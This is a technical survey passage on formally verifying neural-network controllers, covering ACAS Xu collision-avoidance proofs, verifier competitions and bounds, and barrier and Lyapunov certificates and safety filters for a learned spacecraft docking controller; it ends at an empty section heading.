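A property to be verified consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout it. Suppose the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer could define the region as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds above 950 feet per second. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so the condition is that at least one turn scores lower than "clear of conflict". The verifier searches the region for a counterexample and, if it finds one, gives the engineer the exact input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

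The proofs are difficult because each unit replaces its weighted sum z with zero if z is negative, an operation called ReLU. If engineers knew the sign of every sum, the network would reduce to linear equations, and linear programming could quickly decide whether a counterexample exists. Without that knowledge, each unit splits the problem into two cases, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast on every network.

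Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. It extends the simplex method, which solves linear problems by starting from trial values and repairing one violated constraint after another. Reluplex uses two variables for each unit, one for the sum and one for the output, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing the same mismatch five times. Each split also narrows the range of other sums, and a unit whose sum can no longer change sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that they had to split only about a tenth of the units.

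They checked ten properties. Each of the last six concerned a single network.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 hours |
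| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5. With a near intruder approaching from the left, it advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Advice is consistent in certain other regions | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, it never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
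| 8. With large vertical separation, after a weak left turn, it advises weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already suggested such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory. Around one test point, no change of up to 0.025 could alter it, but some change of up to 0.05 could. Larger ranges of change took much longer to check. At another point, the time rose from 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 to about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

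### Bounds, and when to split

Most newer tools start by calculating how high and how low each output can go. If even the worst value in that range meets the condition, the property holds, and no exact solution is needed. The bounds can be too loose to prove a true property, though, as a very small network shows:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1

The output is always zero. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 0.1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds that each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. That range is too wide to prove this, because the method ignores that both units have the same input. It allows one unit to be 1 while the other is 0, which can't happen.

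Symbolic bounds keep track of the dependence on x. On this range ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two end points, and never below αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x

With α = 0 the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1/2 the x term disappears and the upper bound is 1/2. The same argument gives a lower bound of −1/2. These are the best bounds that such lines can give here, and an upper bound of 1/2 is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.1.

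Splitting the input range at x = 0 lets the symbolic calculation prove that y is exactly zero. Both units output 0 when x is negative and x when x is positive, so in the positive case the calculation gives x − x = 0. Splitting helps interval arithmetic much less, because it still gives a range from −1 to 1 for x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic would need ten pieces of width 0.1 on the positive side to prove y ≤ 0.1, and no finite number of pieces would prove that y is exactly zero.

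| Method | No split | Split at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Symbolic bounds with α = 1/2 | −1/2 to 1/2 | 0 |

Branch-and-bound tools repeat these steps automatically. They compute bounds for the whole region and stop if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise they look for a counterexample, and if they find none, they divide the region or split a unit and compute new bounds for each part. The proof is complete once the property is proved for every part.

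The best performers in the latest annual competition for such tools combined symbolic bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The ACAS Xu part now has 186 instances, because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks. Three tools settled every instance within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, finding that the property holds in 139 and is false in 47. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses symbolic bounds but never splits, settled only 92 of the 186, which shows how much splitting matters on real networks.

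### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision by a network, so none of them establishes that the aircraft will not collide during an encounter, which may involve a hundred or more decisions with both aircraft moving between them. Five years after Reluplex, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop was safe. They defined a near mid-air collision as a horizontal separation below 500 feet with no vertical separation. Encounters started at the edge of the system's operating range, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart.

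The more common approach, forward reachability, starts with a set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in after one second, then after two, and so on. If no set includes a collision, the system is safe. But the exact sets soon become too complicated to compute, so tools replace them with simpler, larger ones, and the excess can grow at each step. When one of these larger sets includes a collision, engineers can't tell whether the collision could really happen or appears only because of the excess. Researchers had applied forward methods to these networks, but only for specific scenarios with small sets of initial states.

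Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They also changed the system slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. All states in one grid cell then get the same advisory, and a single run of the network is enough to find it. The method has four steps:

1. Divide all collision states into cells. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and counting the possible previous advisories and vertical motions, there are 1,267,200.
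2. For each cell, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the calculation is exact.
3. Run the networks on the grid cells that this earlier set touches, and keep only the cells where they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves that the collision cell is unreachable, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to count as a starting state. In the latter case, replay the encounter without rounding. If there is no collision, use a finer grid and try again.

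The assumptions favoured the system, since the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the unmanned aircraft followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors made no errors. A collision under these conditions is a serious finding because the networks fail even when everything else works perfectly. A proof of safety under the same conditions would be weak evidence about real flights.

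Bak and Tran usually found collisions within a minute, and they confirmed them in the original system without rounding. In one encounter, the system advised a slow aircraft to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was already too late. More worryingly, in another, the aircraft was moving away from the path of an intruder coming up from behind, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, so its value jumped from −π to π although the geometry had hardly changed. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

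They could prove safety only for part of the operating range. The proof covered unmanned aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 knots or more, faster than an airliner cruises), and it took about 32 minutes to check 3.7 million cases. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second they again found a collision. The proof also applies only if the aircraft's system uses the rounding in flight.

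Bak and Tran then compared their method with simulation, running 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same height, batches averaged about 17 collisions. With changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so a single batch would have about a 93% chance of containing no collisions. In those encounters the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward method found a collision at 964.

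One can reasonably object to judging the system by individual collisions, since a faster intruder that manoeuvres badly enough can hit almost any aircraft. Designers therefore usually compare how many near-collisions occur with and without the system, and by this measure the networks could still be a large improvement. Bak and Tran reply that a system can reduce the total and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as the networks did when they turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. An approving authority needs to know about both effects.

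They suggest that rounding could be attractive for certification, because a rounded network behaves like a large lookup table. The method only has to run the network, so it works for any size or type of network, usually with a small loss of performance. But it is practical only for networks with few inputs. With ten steps per input, five inputs give 100,000 cells and ten inputs give ten billion.

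### A Boeing network trained by reinforcement learning

Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating a table. Cofer (2023) summarises the results in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides from Collins Aerospace. As expected, the network always turns away from the intruder when both aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart. But the analysis also found that the network does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

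For ACAS Xu, engineers could check a suspicious output against the table, but here they had no table and had to decide for themselves what the network should do. Unlike training, the verifier gave them an exact statement about a whole range of situations, including ones that the training flights may rarely or never have reached.

The danger of the missing turn depends on the closed loop. If the network always turns early enough, the aircraft may never get that close to an oncoming intruder, and the fault would have no effect. If a sensor detects the intruder late, the aircraft could already be that close when the encounter starts. Marabou checked only the network, so its result can't show whether the aircraft would reach that situation. Cofer's slides also raise the questions of how to use such findings to improve the reinforcement learning and how much of the input space the checked properties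 cover.

### How far verification reaches

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent.

The largest network in 2026 was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property concerns small changes to the pixels of one image, so the region is tiny compared with the set of all images. The same tool settled only 38 of 60 instances from much smaller image classifiers, though the organisers had chosen those instances partly for their difficulty. How hard a proof is therefore depends less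 on the number of parameters than on the number of units whose sums can change sign within the region, because those units may need splitting.

Researchers are also still learning new things about the ACAS Xu networks. In 2026 the organisers added 50 monotonicity claims, which state that an output should move in only one direction as an input rises. All 50 were false. This is not necessarily a fault, because the original table may not be monotonic either.

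Closed-loop verification works at a much smaller scale. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a new tool, CLIPPER, on the 2025 suite of the main closed-loop competition. The suite has 12 problems from nine systems, in which a controller must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. The largest system is an aeroplane with 12 state variables. CLIPPER and another tool, immrax, solved it, but the established tool CORA could not reach a conclusion. All of these results use discrete time steps, and the paper warns that performance in continuous time may differ. A few of the suite's original requirements turned out to be false.

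The limits on scale matter less for controllers than for other networks, because many controllers have only a few numerical inputs. Cofer argues that aviation can make progress on such networks now, even at level A, if the applicant follows a full learning assurance process and can justify that there is no unintended behaviour. He doesn't expect large vision networks to meet that standard yet. He also notes that these low-complexity functions often don't need machine learning, and that designers use it to save memory or computing time.

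### Choosing the right property

Property 2 may show how easily engineers can write a wrong requirement. It was false for 35 of 36 networks, and the developers then decided that this was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. Either the original property was wrong, or the developers relaxed a valid requirement after failing to meet it. In both cases an authority would want to see their reasons, and preferably a requirement set before they saw the result.

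When a network imitates a table, engineers can derive properties from the table. For other controllers, they can start with the closed-loop requirement, such as a minimum separation, which is easier to justify than a rule about a single decision. Nobody can directly write down the input region for camera images.

Translating a property into a verifier's input format can also introduce mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old format lacked a well-defined syntax, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The old format also could not express properties that compare several runs of a network. The new format has a formal grammar and strict types, which should reduce the risk that a tool proves something other than what the engineer intended.

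### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round after nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because there isn't room for the last digit, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Two processors that add up a unit's inputs in a different order can therefore get different sums, and near a boundary between advisories the network may produce a different advisory on each.

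The verifier makes rounding errors too. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and reset its equations when the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness. Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem by running the actual network, although they still use numerical optimisation for the movement of the aircraft.

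Engineers can protect a proof against rounding by adding a margin. Suppose the aircraft's computer calculates each score to within 0.0004 of the exact value. If the verifier proves that some turn always beats "clear of conflict" by at least 0.001, rounding can't reverse the order, because it can bring the two scores closer by at most 0.0008. This requires a reliable error bound for the processor and software on the aircraft. If the developers store the weights with fewer bits, they should verify the converted network. PyRAT's developers claim that it accounts for floating-point errors in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor, but this doesn't cover differences in the aircraft's computer.

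Verifiers can also contain bugs. In 2026 the organisers marked at least one answer incorrect for eight of the 13 tools, including one answer from the winner. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer attributes many of them to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous because there is no such simple test for it.

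An unsound verifier can get through a competition benchmark without a recorded error. SobolBox samples inputs and reports a property as true if the outputs it has seen are well within the limits. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, but on ACAS Xu it reported 115 properties as true without a recorded error. In another benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of two image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result may be a real advance or an undetected error. The organisers count a claimed proof as wrong only if somebody finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases where counterexamples were easy to find.

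Some benchmarks now include known answers or hard-to-find counterexamples, which helps expose false proofs. A stronger remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Suppose one branch of the search requires x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.5, which contradicts the first, so this branch contains no counterexample. The verifier may need hours to find the right combination of constraints for each branch, but a checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do in exact arithmetic. Engineers then need to trust only the short checker and the description of the problem. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) finds that work on formalising networks has so far developed separately from mainstream verifiers.

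### Keeping part of the table

Engineers at Airbus and their research partners have proposed a hybrid that doesn't require the networks to be right everywhere. Before the system enters service, they compare the network with the table in each region of the input space. The aircraft uses the network where they can show that its advice is acceptable, and stored table entries elsewhere. Conventional software, simple enough for ordinary DO-178C methods, chooses between the two. A failed or unfinished proof then means storing more of the table, but it doesn't prevent approval. If 5 per cent of the original table had to stay, for example, it would take about 100 megabytes, far more than the networks.

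The safety of the hybrid therefore depends on the table, which the comparison treats as correct. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so they did not establish whether the table would have avoided the collisions they found. The table may not have prevented at least one of them, in which the slow aircraft collided because the intruder came into range too late. Bak and Tran suggest extending that range, and imitating the same table more closely would not extend it.

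## A learned spacecraft docking controller, and functions that certify safety

Checking the ACAS Xu networks over a whole encounter took a much harder calculation than checking a single decision. A certificate function can avoid that calculation. It assigns a number to every state, and if that number changes in the right way over one step from every relevant state, the closed loop has the desired property over any number of steps. Lyapunov functions certify stability this way, and barrier functions certify safety. Researchers have tested both on a learned docking controller for a simulated spacecraft.

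### The docking task

The task comes from a set of aerospace test problems for safe reinforcement learning that Ravaioli and colleagues released in 2022. A 12-kilogram craft has to reach another spacecraft, the target, without breaking a speed limit. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used a version in which the craft moves in a plane. With the target at the origin, the equations of motion are

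x″ = 2n·y′ + 3n²·x + Fx/m
y″ = −2n·x′ + Fy/m

where x and y are the craft's position, one prime marks a velocity and two an acceleration, m is the mass, and Fx and Fy are the thrusts, each at most 1 newton in either direction. The constant n, 0.001027 radians per second, is the target's orbital rate, which gives one orbit in about 102 minutes. The terms with n appear because the coordinates turn with the orbit. The equations are a linear approximation for two craft that are close together, with the target in a circular orbit.

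The craft may go no faster than 0.2 + 2n·d metres per second, where d is its distance from the target in metres. The limit falls from 0.41 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s at the target. A craft that approaches from 100 metres exactly at the limit has to decelerate at about 0.0008 m/s², a hundredth of what full thrust provides.

Trained policies still broke the speed limit, and making the network larger did not reliably prevent this. Mandal and colleagues trained networks of seven sizes with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and ran each from 4,000 random starts within 10 metres of the target in each direction. The smallest network always obeyed the limit but docked in only a tenth of its runs. The other six docked in at least 99 per cent of runs, but some often broke the limit. A network with two layers of 16 units obeyed it in 30 per cent of runs, while networks with two layers of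 32, 64 and 200 units obeyed it in 5, 100 and 92 per cent respectively.

### A barrier function and a safety filter

One dimension is enough to show how a barrier function works. A craft flies straight at a target r metres away with closing speed v, and its thrusters can slow it by at most a. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Let

h = r − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The craft is safe while h ≥ 0. To keep it there, the controller has to satisfy

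h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number that the designer picks. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt), which stays above zero. The states with h ≥ 0 thus form an invariant set. A Lyapunov function must never rise anywhere in the region it covers, whereas a barrier function can move either way as long as it doesn't cross zero. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, point out that every Lyapunov function also supplies barrier functions, because the system can't climb out of any of its levels.

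A safety filter uses this condition to correct a policy that nobody has verified. Write u for the braking, so that v′ = −u. Then h′ = −v + vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

Take r = 100 m, v = 4 m/s, a = 0.1 m/s² and α = 0.1 per second. The stopping distance is 80 metres, so h is 20 metres, and the filter demands braking of at least 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 m/s². If the policy proposes 0.07, the filter passes it on. If the policy proposes 0.02, the filter raises it to 0.05. In general the filter solves

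minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²  subject to  h′ ≥ −αh

so it applies the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. For most vehicle models h′ depends linearly on the commands, and the calculation is then a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

The value of α sets how early the filter intervenes. In this example, it would require no braking yet with α = 0.2, and 0.075 m/s² with α = 0.05. The choice of h matters more. Because h includes the stopping distance, full braking always satisfies the condition, since u = a gives h′ = 0. An acceptable command therefore exists in every safe state, provided that the thrusters perform as modelled. If h were only the distance r, its rate of change would be −v, which no command can alter instantly, so the filter could do nothing until it was too late.

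Suppose the thrusters deliver at most 0.08 m/s², perhaps because a valve is partly blocked. The stopping distance at 4 m/s is then 100 metres. The true margin is zero, so the craft must brake fully at once. The filter still computes a margin of 20 metres and accepts braking of 0.05 m/s². If the policy never brakes harder than the filter requires, its braking takes about 11 seconds to reach 0.08 m/s², and the craft hits the target at about 1 m/s. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes 0.1 m/s² of braking. A designer who distrusts the thrusters can build h with a lower value of a, but the craft will then approach more slowly on every flight.

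A filter can also keep the craft safe but prevent it from docking. Dawson and colleagues describe deadlock, in which the system stops because no safe command moves it closer to its goal. Safety, in the technical sense, means that something bad never happens, so proving it does not prove liveness, the property that something good eventually happens. Liveness needs a separate proof.

### Computing the safe set, or planning a way out

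Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest set of states from which the system can still stay safe. Let ℓ(x) be a function that is negative exactly in the failure states. For each state, the method finds the lowest value ℓ will ever reach if the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible and disturbances push it as low as possible. The largest safe set contains the states where this value is zero or more, and the values also show which commands keep the system inside the set. In the braking example, we can find the set by hand. It is h ≥ 0, since a craft with less than its stopping distance left will hit the target whatever it does. For most systems, a computer has to solve a partial differential equation on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, each extra variable multiplies the number of points by 100. Planar docking has four variables and needs 10⁸ points, or 400 megabytes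 at four bytes each. Docking in three dimensions has six variables and needs 10¹² points, or 4 terabytes.

A predictive safety filter runs in flight and never computes the whole set. At each step it searches for a sequence of commands that respects all limits and ends in a small set of states engineers have already shown to be safe, such as being at rest at a distance. The first command must also be as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. If the filter finds such a plan, it applies the first command. If it finds none at the next step, it continues with the rest of the previous plan, which still ends in one of the safe states. In the braking example, 40 seconds of full braking brings the craft to rest 20 metres from the target, so a plan exists. The filter needs a computer that can solve this problem at every step and a model that is accurate over the whole plan. With the weaker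 thrusters, a craft predicted to stop 20 metres short would stop at the target itself.

### Training a certificate together with the policy

Finding h by hand was easy for a craft moving along a line, but Dawson and colleagues say that guessing the right form for complicated systems has taken great effort, intuition and luck. Older automatic methods mostly assume that the equations of motion are polynomials. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, add that such methods are sensitive to numerical error and generally unsound. They and others therefore train a neural network to produce a candidate certificate, then check it using a solver with a soundness guarantee.

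Mandal and colleagues did this for docking, with one function V that covers both safety and arrival. With the settings they chose, the conditions are:

- V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V ≥ 1.00001 at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal with V ≤ 1, the next step lowers V by at least 0.0000001.

If a craft starts with V ≤ 1, V can only decrease, so the craft never reaches an unsafe state. V also has a lowest value, so it can't decrease for ever, and the craft must eventually enter the goal, the only place where V can stop decreasing. The verifier only has to check a single time step. Typical policies took at least 50 steps to dock, and following one through 50 steps would mean analysing 50 linked copies of the network.

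The networks were small. The policy had two layers of 20 units and the certificate two layers of 30, about 1,600 weights together, against 13,000 in one ACAS Xu network. Training went as follows:

1. Train a first policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Adjust the policy and the certificate together until no state in the training data violates a condition. The reward plays no part in this step.
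3. Ask Marabou, the verifier from the Boeing study, for any state that violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, add states near the counterexample to the training data and return to step 2. If it proves that there is none, stop.

In step 2, training targeted a drop in V of at least 0.0001 per step, a thousand times what the verifier would require, so that small errors between the training points would do no harm. Adding several states around each counterexample, rather than the counterexample alone, made the network less likely to correct its error only at that point.

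The basic loop almost always failed, so Mandal and colleagues made two changes. First, they hard-coded V as −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region. The network then had to learn V only for the states in between, and the second condition held automatically. Second, they built certificates in stages. The first policy and certificate covered starting states close to the target. Each later pair covered a larger square, and its goal was to reach any state the previous certificate covered. As the spacecraft approached, a simple rule switched from the outer policies to the inner ones.

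Each attempt had five trials and a 12-hour limit. The craft started at rest in a square around the target. The table gives the number of successes and their average time.

| Starting square | Plain certificate | With fixed values | With fixed values, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5 (3.0 h) | 5 of 5 (1.4 h) | – |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (1.9 h) | – |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (1.8 h) | 5 of 5 (2.6 h) |
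| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (1.8 h) |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2.7 h) |
| ±11 m | – | – | 5 of 5 (7.7 h) |

For ±4 and ±5 metres, several sequences of stages worked, and the table shows the one that was fastest on average. The largest certificate had five stages, and its best time was 5.7 hours. These totals count only the fastest trial of each earlier stage. The five-stage certificate began from the ±3 metre square, where three of the five trials ran out of time. A team that runs five trials in parallel could match the 5.7 hours, but would use several times as much computing.

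### What the docking proof covers

The proof covers the closed loop and every state in its region, but the region is small. In the original task, the craft starts up to 150 metres away. Within the ±11 metre square, the speed limit varies only between 0.20 and 0.23 m/s, so the part of the rule that depends on distance has little effect. The craft also has to start at rest. A craft that arrives from farther out, already moving, is covered only if it enters a state with V ≤ 1.

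The proof of arrival sets only a very loose deadline. If V has to fall by 1 in steps of 0.0000001, the craft may take ten million steps, which is nearly four months at one step per second. In simulation the craft docks in about a minute at that rate, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this. It also doesn't guarantee that the craft will stay at the goal. Edwards and colleagues treat "remain" as a separate requirement from "arrive" and "avoid", with its own certificate. Mandal and colleagues proved only "arrive" and "avoid", so the craft could in principle enter the goal, a square 0.7 metres across, and drift out again.

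Rounding is also a concern here, because the required drop in V is about the distance between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. A slightly different thrust command on the flight computer could use up that margin, unless the actual drop is closer to the larger target used in training.

The speed limit contains a square root, which Marabou can't handle. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) replace the square root with straight-line bounds in 400 directions. The bounds exceed the true speed by at most 0.003 per cent and err towards calling a state unsafe, so the approximation loses very little precision and keeps the proof sound. The proof also relies on less secure physical assumptions: that the linear equations are exact, that the thrusters deliver what the policy commands, and that the controller receives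 the craft's exact position and velocity.

### Proofs that fell short

The same paper reports other attempts on the docking task, most of which failed. The most successful used k-induction, which takes an arbitrary state, follows the closed loop for k steps and checks that some quantity has improved. Because a craft moving away from the target needs time to turn round, Mandal and colleagues checked that either its distance or its speed had fallen after k steps, rather than distance alone. They measured each as the sum of the absolute values of its x and y components. A craft that never got nearer would have to keep losing speed, and since speed can't go below zero, it must at some point start moving towards the target.

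They proved this for positions within ±25 metres and velocities within ±0.2 m/s in each direction. The verifier needed 71 subregions and values of k up to 12. Half the subregions took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes. Those near the target were the hardest. The result does not prove that the craft will dock, because it could start towards the target, turn away, and start again for ever. Proving docking would also require showing that a craft moving towards the target always gets closer by some fixed amount, which Mandal and colleagues left to future work.

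The original policy had failed even this test. From a point about 0.7 metres from the target and almost at rest, it moved steadily away and turned back only many steps later. It may well have docked eventually, but a proof by induction fails on such paths. The team redesigned the policy to make it easier to verify. They cut its layers from 256 units to 20, removed its current speed and the speed limit from its inputs, started training 5 metres from the target instead of 150, and rewarded it for reducing the same distance measure that the proof used. With the retrained policy, the craft flew almost directly to the target. An applicant who is free to choose the training method can often make verification much easier this way, but would then need to confirm that the smaller policy still flies well enough over the full range.

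Forward reachability failed because the team couldn't find a chain of sets that ended inside the goal. They couldn't make the earlier sets large enough when they worked backwards from the goal. They also divided positions and velocities into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever any state in the first could reach the second in one step. Docking would follow if the arrows formed no loops and never led out of the grid. But some state in cell A may reach B, and a different state in B may reach C, so the arrows connect A to C even if no craft can make that trip. In one such false path, the craft approached the target for three steps, reversed its velocity in the fourth, and flew off the grid. Smaller cells didn't remove the loops. A backward search over cells had worked for some ACAS Xu encounters, where an aircraft flies at hundreds of feet per second and soon leaves the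 area. But a docking craft is nearly at rest close to the target, so it may stay in one cell or move to any neighbour.

### Training with and without a filter

A safety filter can also run during training, so that the policy explores without breaking the rules. It's unclear whether this produces a better policy, and earlier evidence was poor. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published comparisons and found that in some of them the safe method had easier starting positions or more careful tuning. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared.

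They then trained 880 policies, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training rule, and tested each with the filter on and off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking in two and three dimensions. In their docking task, which differs from the one above, the craft starts 100 to 150 metres away and must come within 20 metres of the target at no more than 0.2 m/s. Some filters made the smallest correction, as in the quadratic program, and others switched to a backup controller. The table shows two-dimensional docking with a switching filter and PPO, an algorithm that learns from the current policy's own actions.

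| Training | Docks, filter on | Docks, filter off | Unsafe steps per run, filter off | Steps per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 | 261 |
| No filter, penalty for unsafe steps | 67% | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 | 230 |
| Filter, penalty when it intervenes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |
| Filter, policy learns from the corrected command | 0% | 0% | 18 | 18 |

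Without their filter, the policies in the third row still did well at docking but were unsafe in two steps out of three. They had learned to fly too fast and rely on the filter to correct them, and it intervened in 242 steps of an average run. A small penalty for each intervention removed nearly all of this behaviour but made the approach take three times as long. Penalising unsafe steps without any filter gave almost the same safety record but fewer successful dockings. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward matters more than safe exploration.

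Policies depended more on a filter that simulates its backup controller to determine when to intervene. Without a penalty, they docked in 92 per cent of runs with this filter on and 34 per cent with it off. With a penalty, the rates still differed in two dimensions, at 73 and 46 per cent, but in three dimensions the policies docked about equally often with the filter on or off. These rates are averages over ten random starts of training. Some policies became dependent while others with identical settings did not, so developers can't tell from the training method whether a policy depends on its filter and have to test it with the filter off.

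Policies trained with the closest-command filters succeeded early but learned more slowly overall. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because a filter that gently steers the policy away from the boundary also keeps it from encountering varied situations, whereas a switching filter doesn't intervene until the last moment.

Dependence on the filter is harmful if the filter might fail or be removed later, but acceptable in a design that always keeps it on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it, to communicate less often. Disabling the filter and its penalty shortened the average interval between commands from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The quadrotor also strayed about three times as far from its desired state by one measure. The paper argues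 that the policy can use the filter's hard limit, and that a reward built on a Lyapunov function doesn't replace that limit. In Hamilton's study, even the docking policies with the fewest violations broke a rule about once per run, which is a strong reason to keep the filter on. The safety claim then depends much more on the filter, its model and its sensors than on the policy.

### Checking the certificate in flight

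The craft will never visit most of the states that a verifier checks. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose checking the certificate during operation, and only on the states the system may reach next. Their monitor measures the current state, computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time, and verifies the barrier function on that region. If the check fails, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a fallback.

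Checking a certificate only around the predicted path can take far fewer points than checking it over the whole state space. If one line through the state space takes 100 points, a grid over all four variables of planar docking takes 10⁸, while a single path of similar length still takes about 100. Real monitors need a number between these two because they have to check a region around the path.

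Each check must finish before the next measurement and cover two measurement intervals plus the time the fallback takes. If measurements came every second and the fallback took 40 seconds to stop the craft, the monitor would have to look 42 seconds ahead, and the region it has to verify grows with that time. Henzinger and colleagues report that the monitor found violations in a satellite rendezvous simulation with little computing overhead. It works without information about the policy's internals but requires a trustworthy bound on how the craft can move, so a thruster fault outside that bound would defeat it too. The larger difference for an authority is that a proof before launch rules out violations in the region it covers, whereas a monitor finds them in service and then relies on the fallback.

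The worked examples, including the rendezvous, were still modest in 2025 and 2026. *Learning When to Act* tested a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor, and the closed-loop competition included a 12-variable aeroplane. Learned certificates have been used for much larger systems, but with weaker guarantees. Dawson and colleagues cite certificates for groups of more than 1,000 agents and call the control provably safe. But Mandal and colleagues list learned barrier functions for multi-agent control among the methods that by design can't give rigorous guarantees, because they learn from data and skip formal verification.

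### Replacing the model with samples

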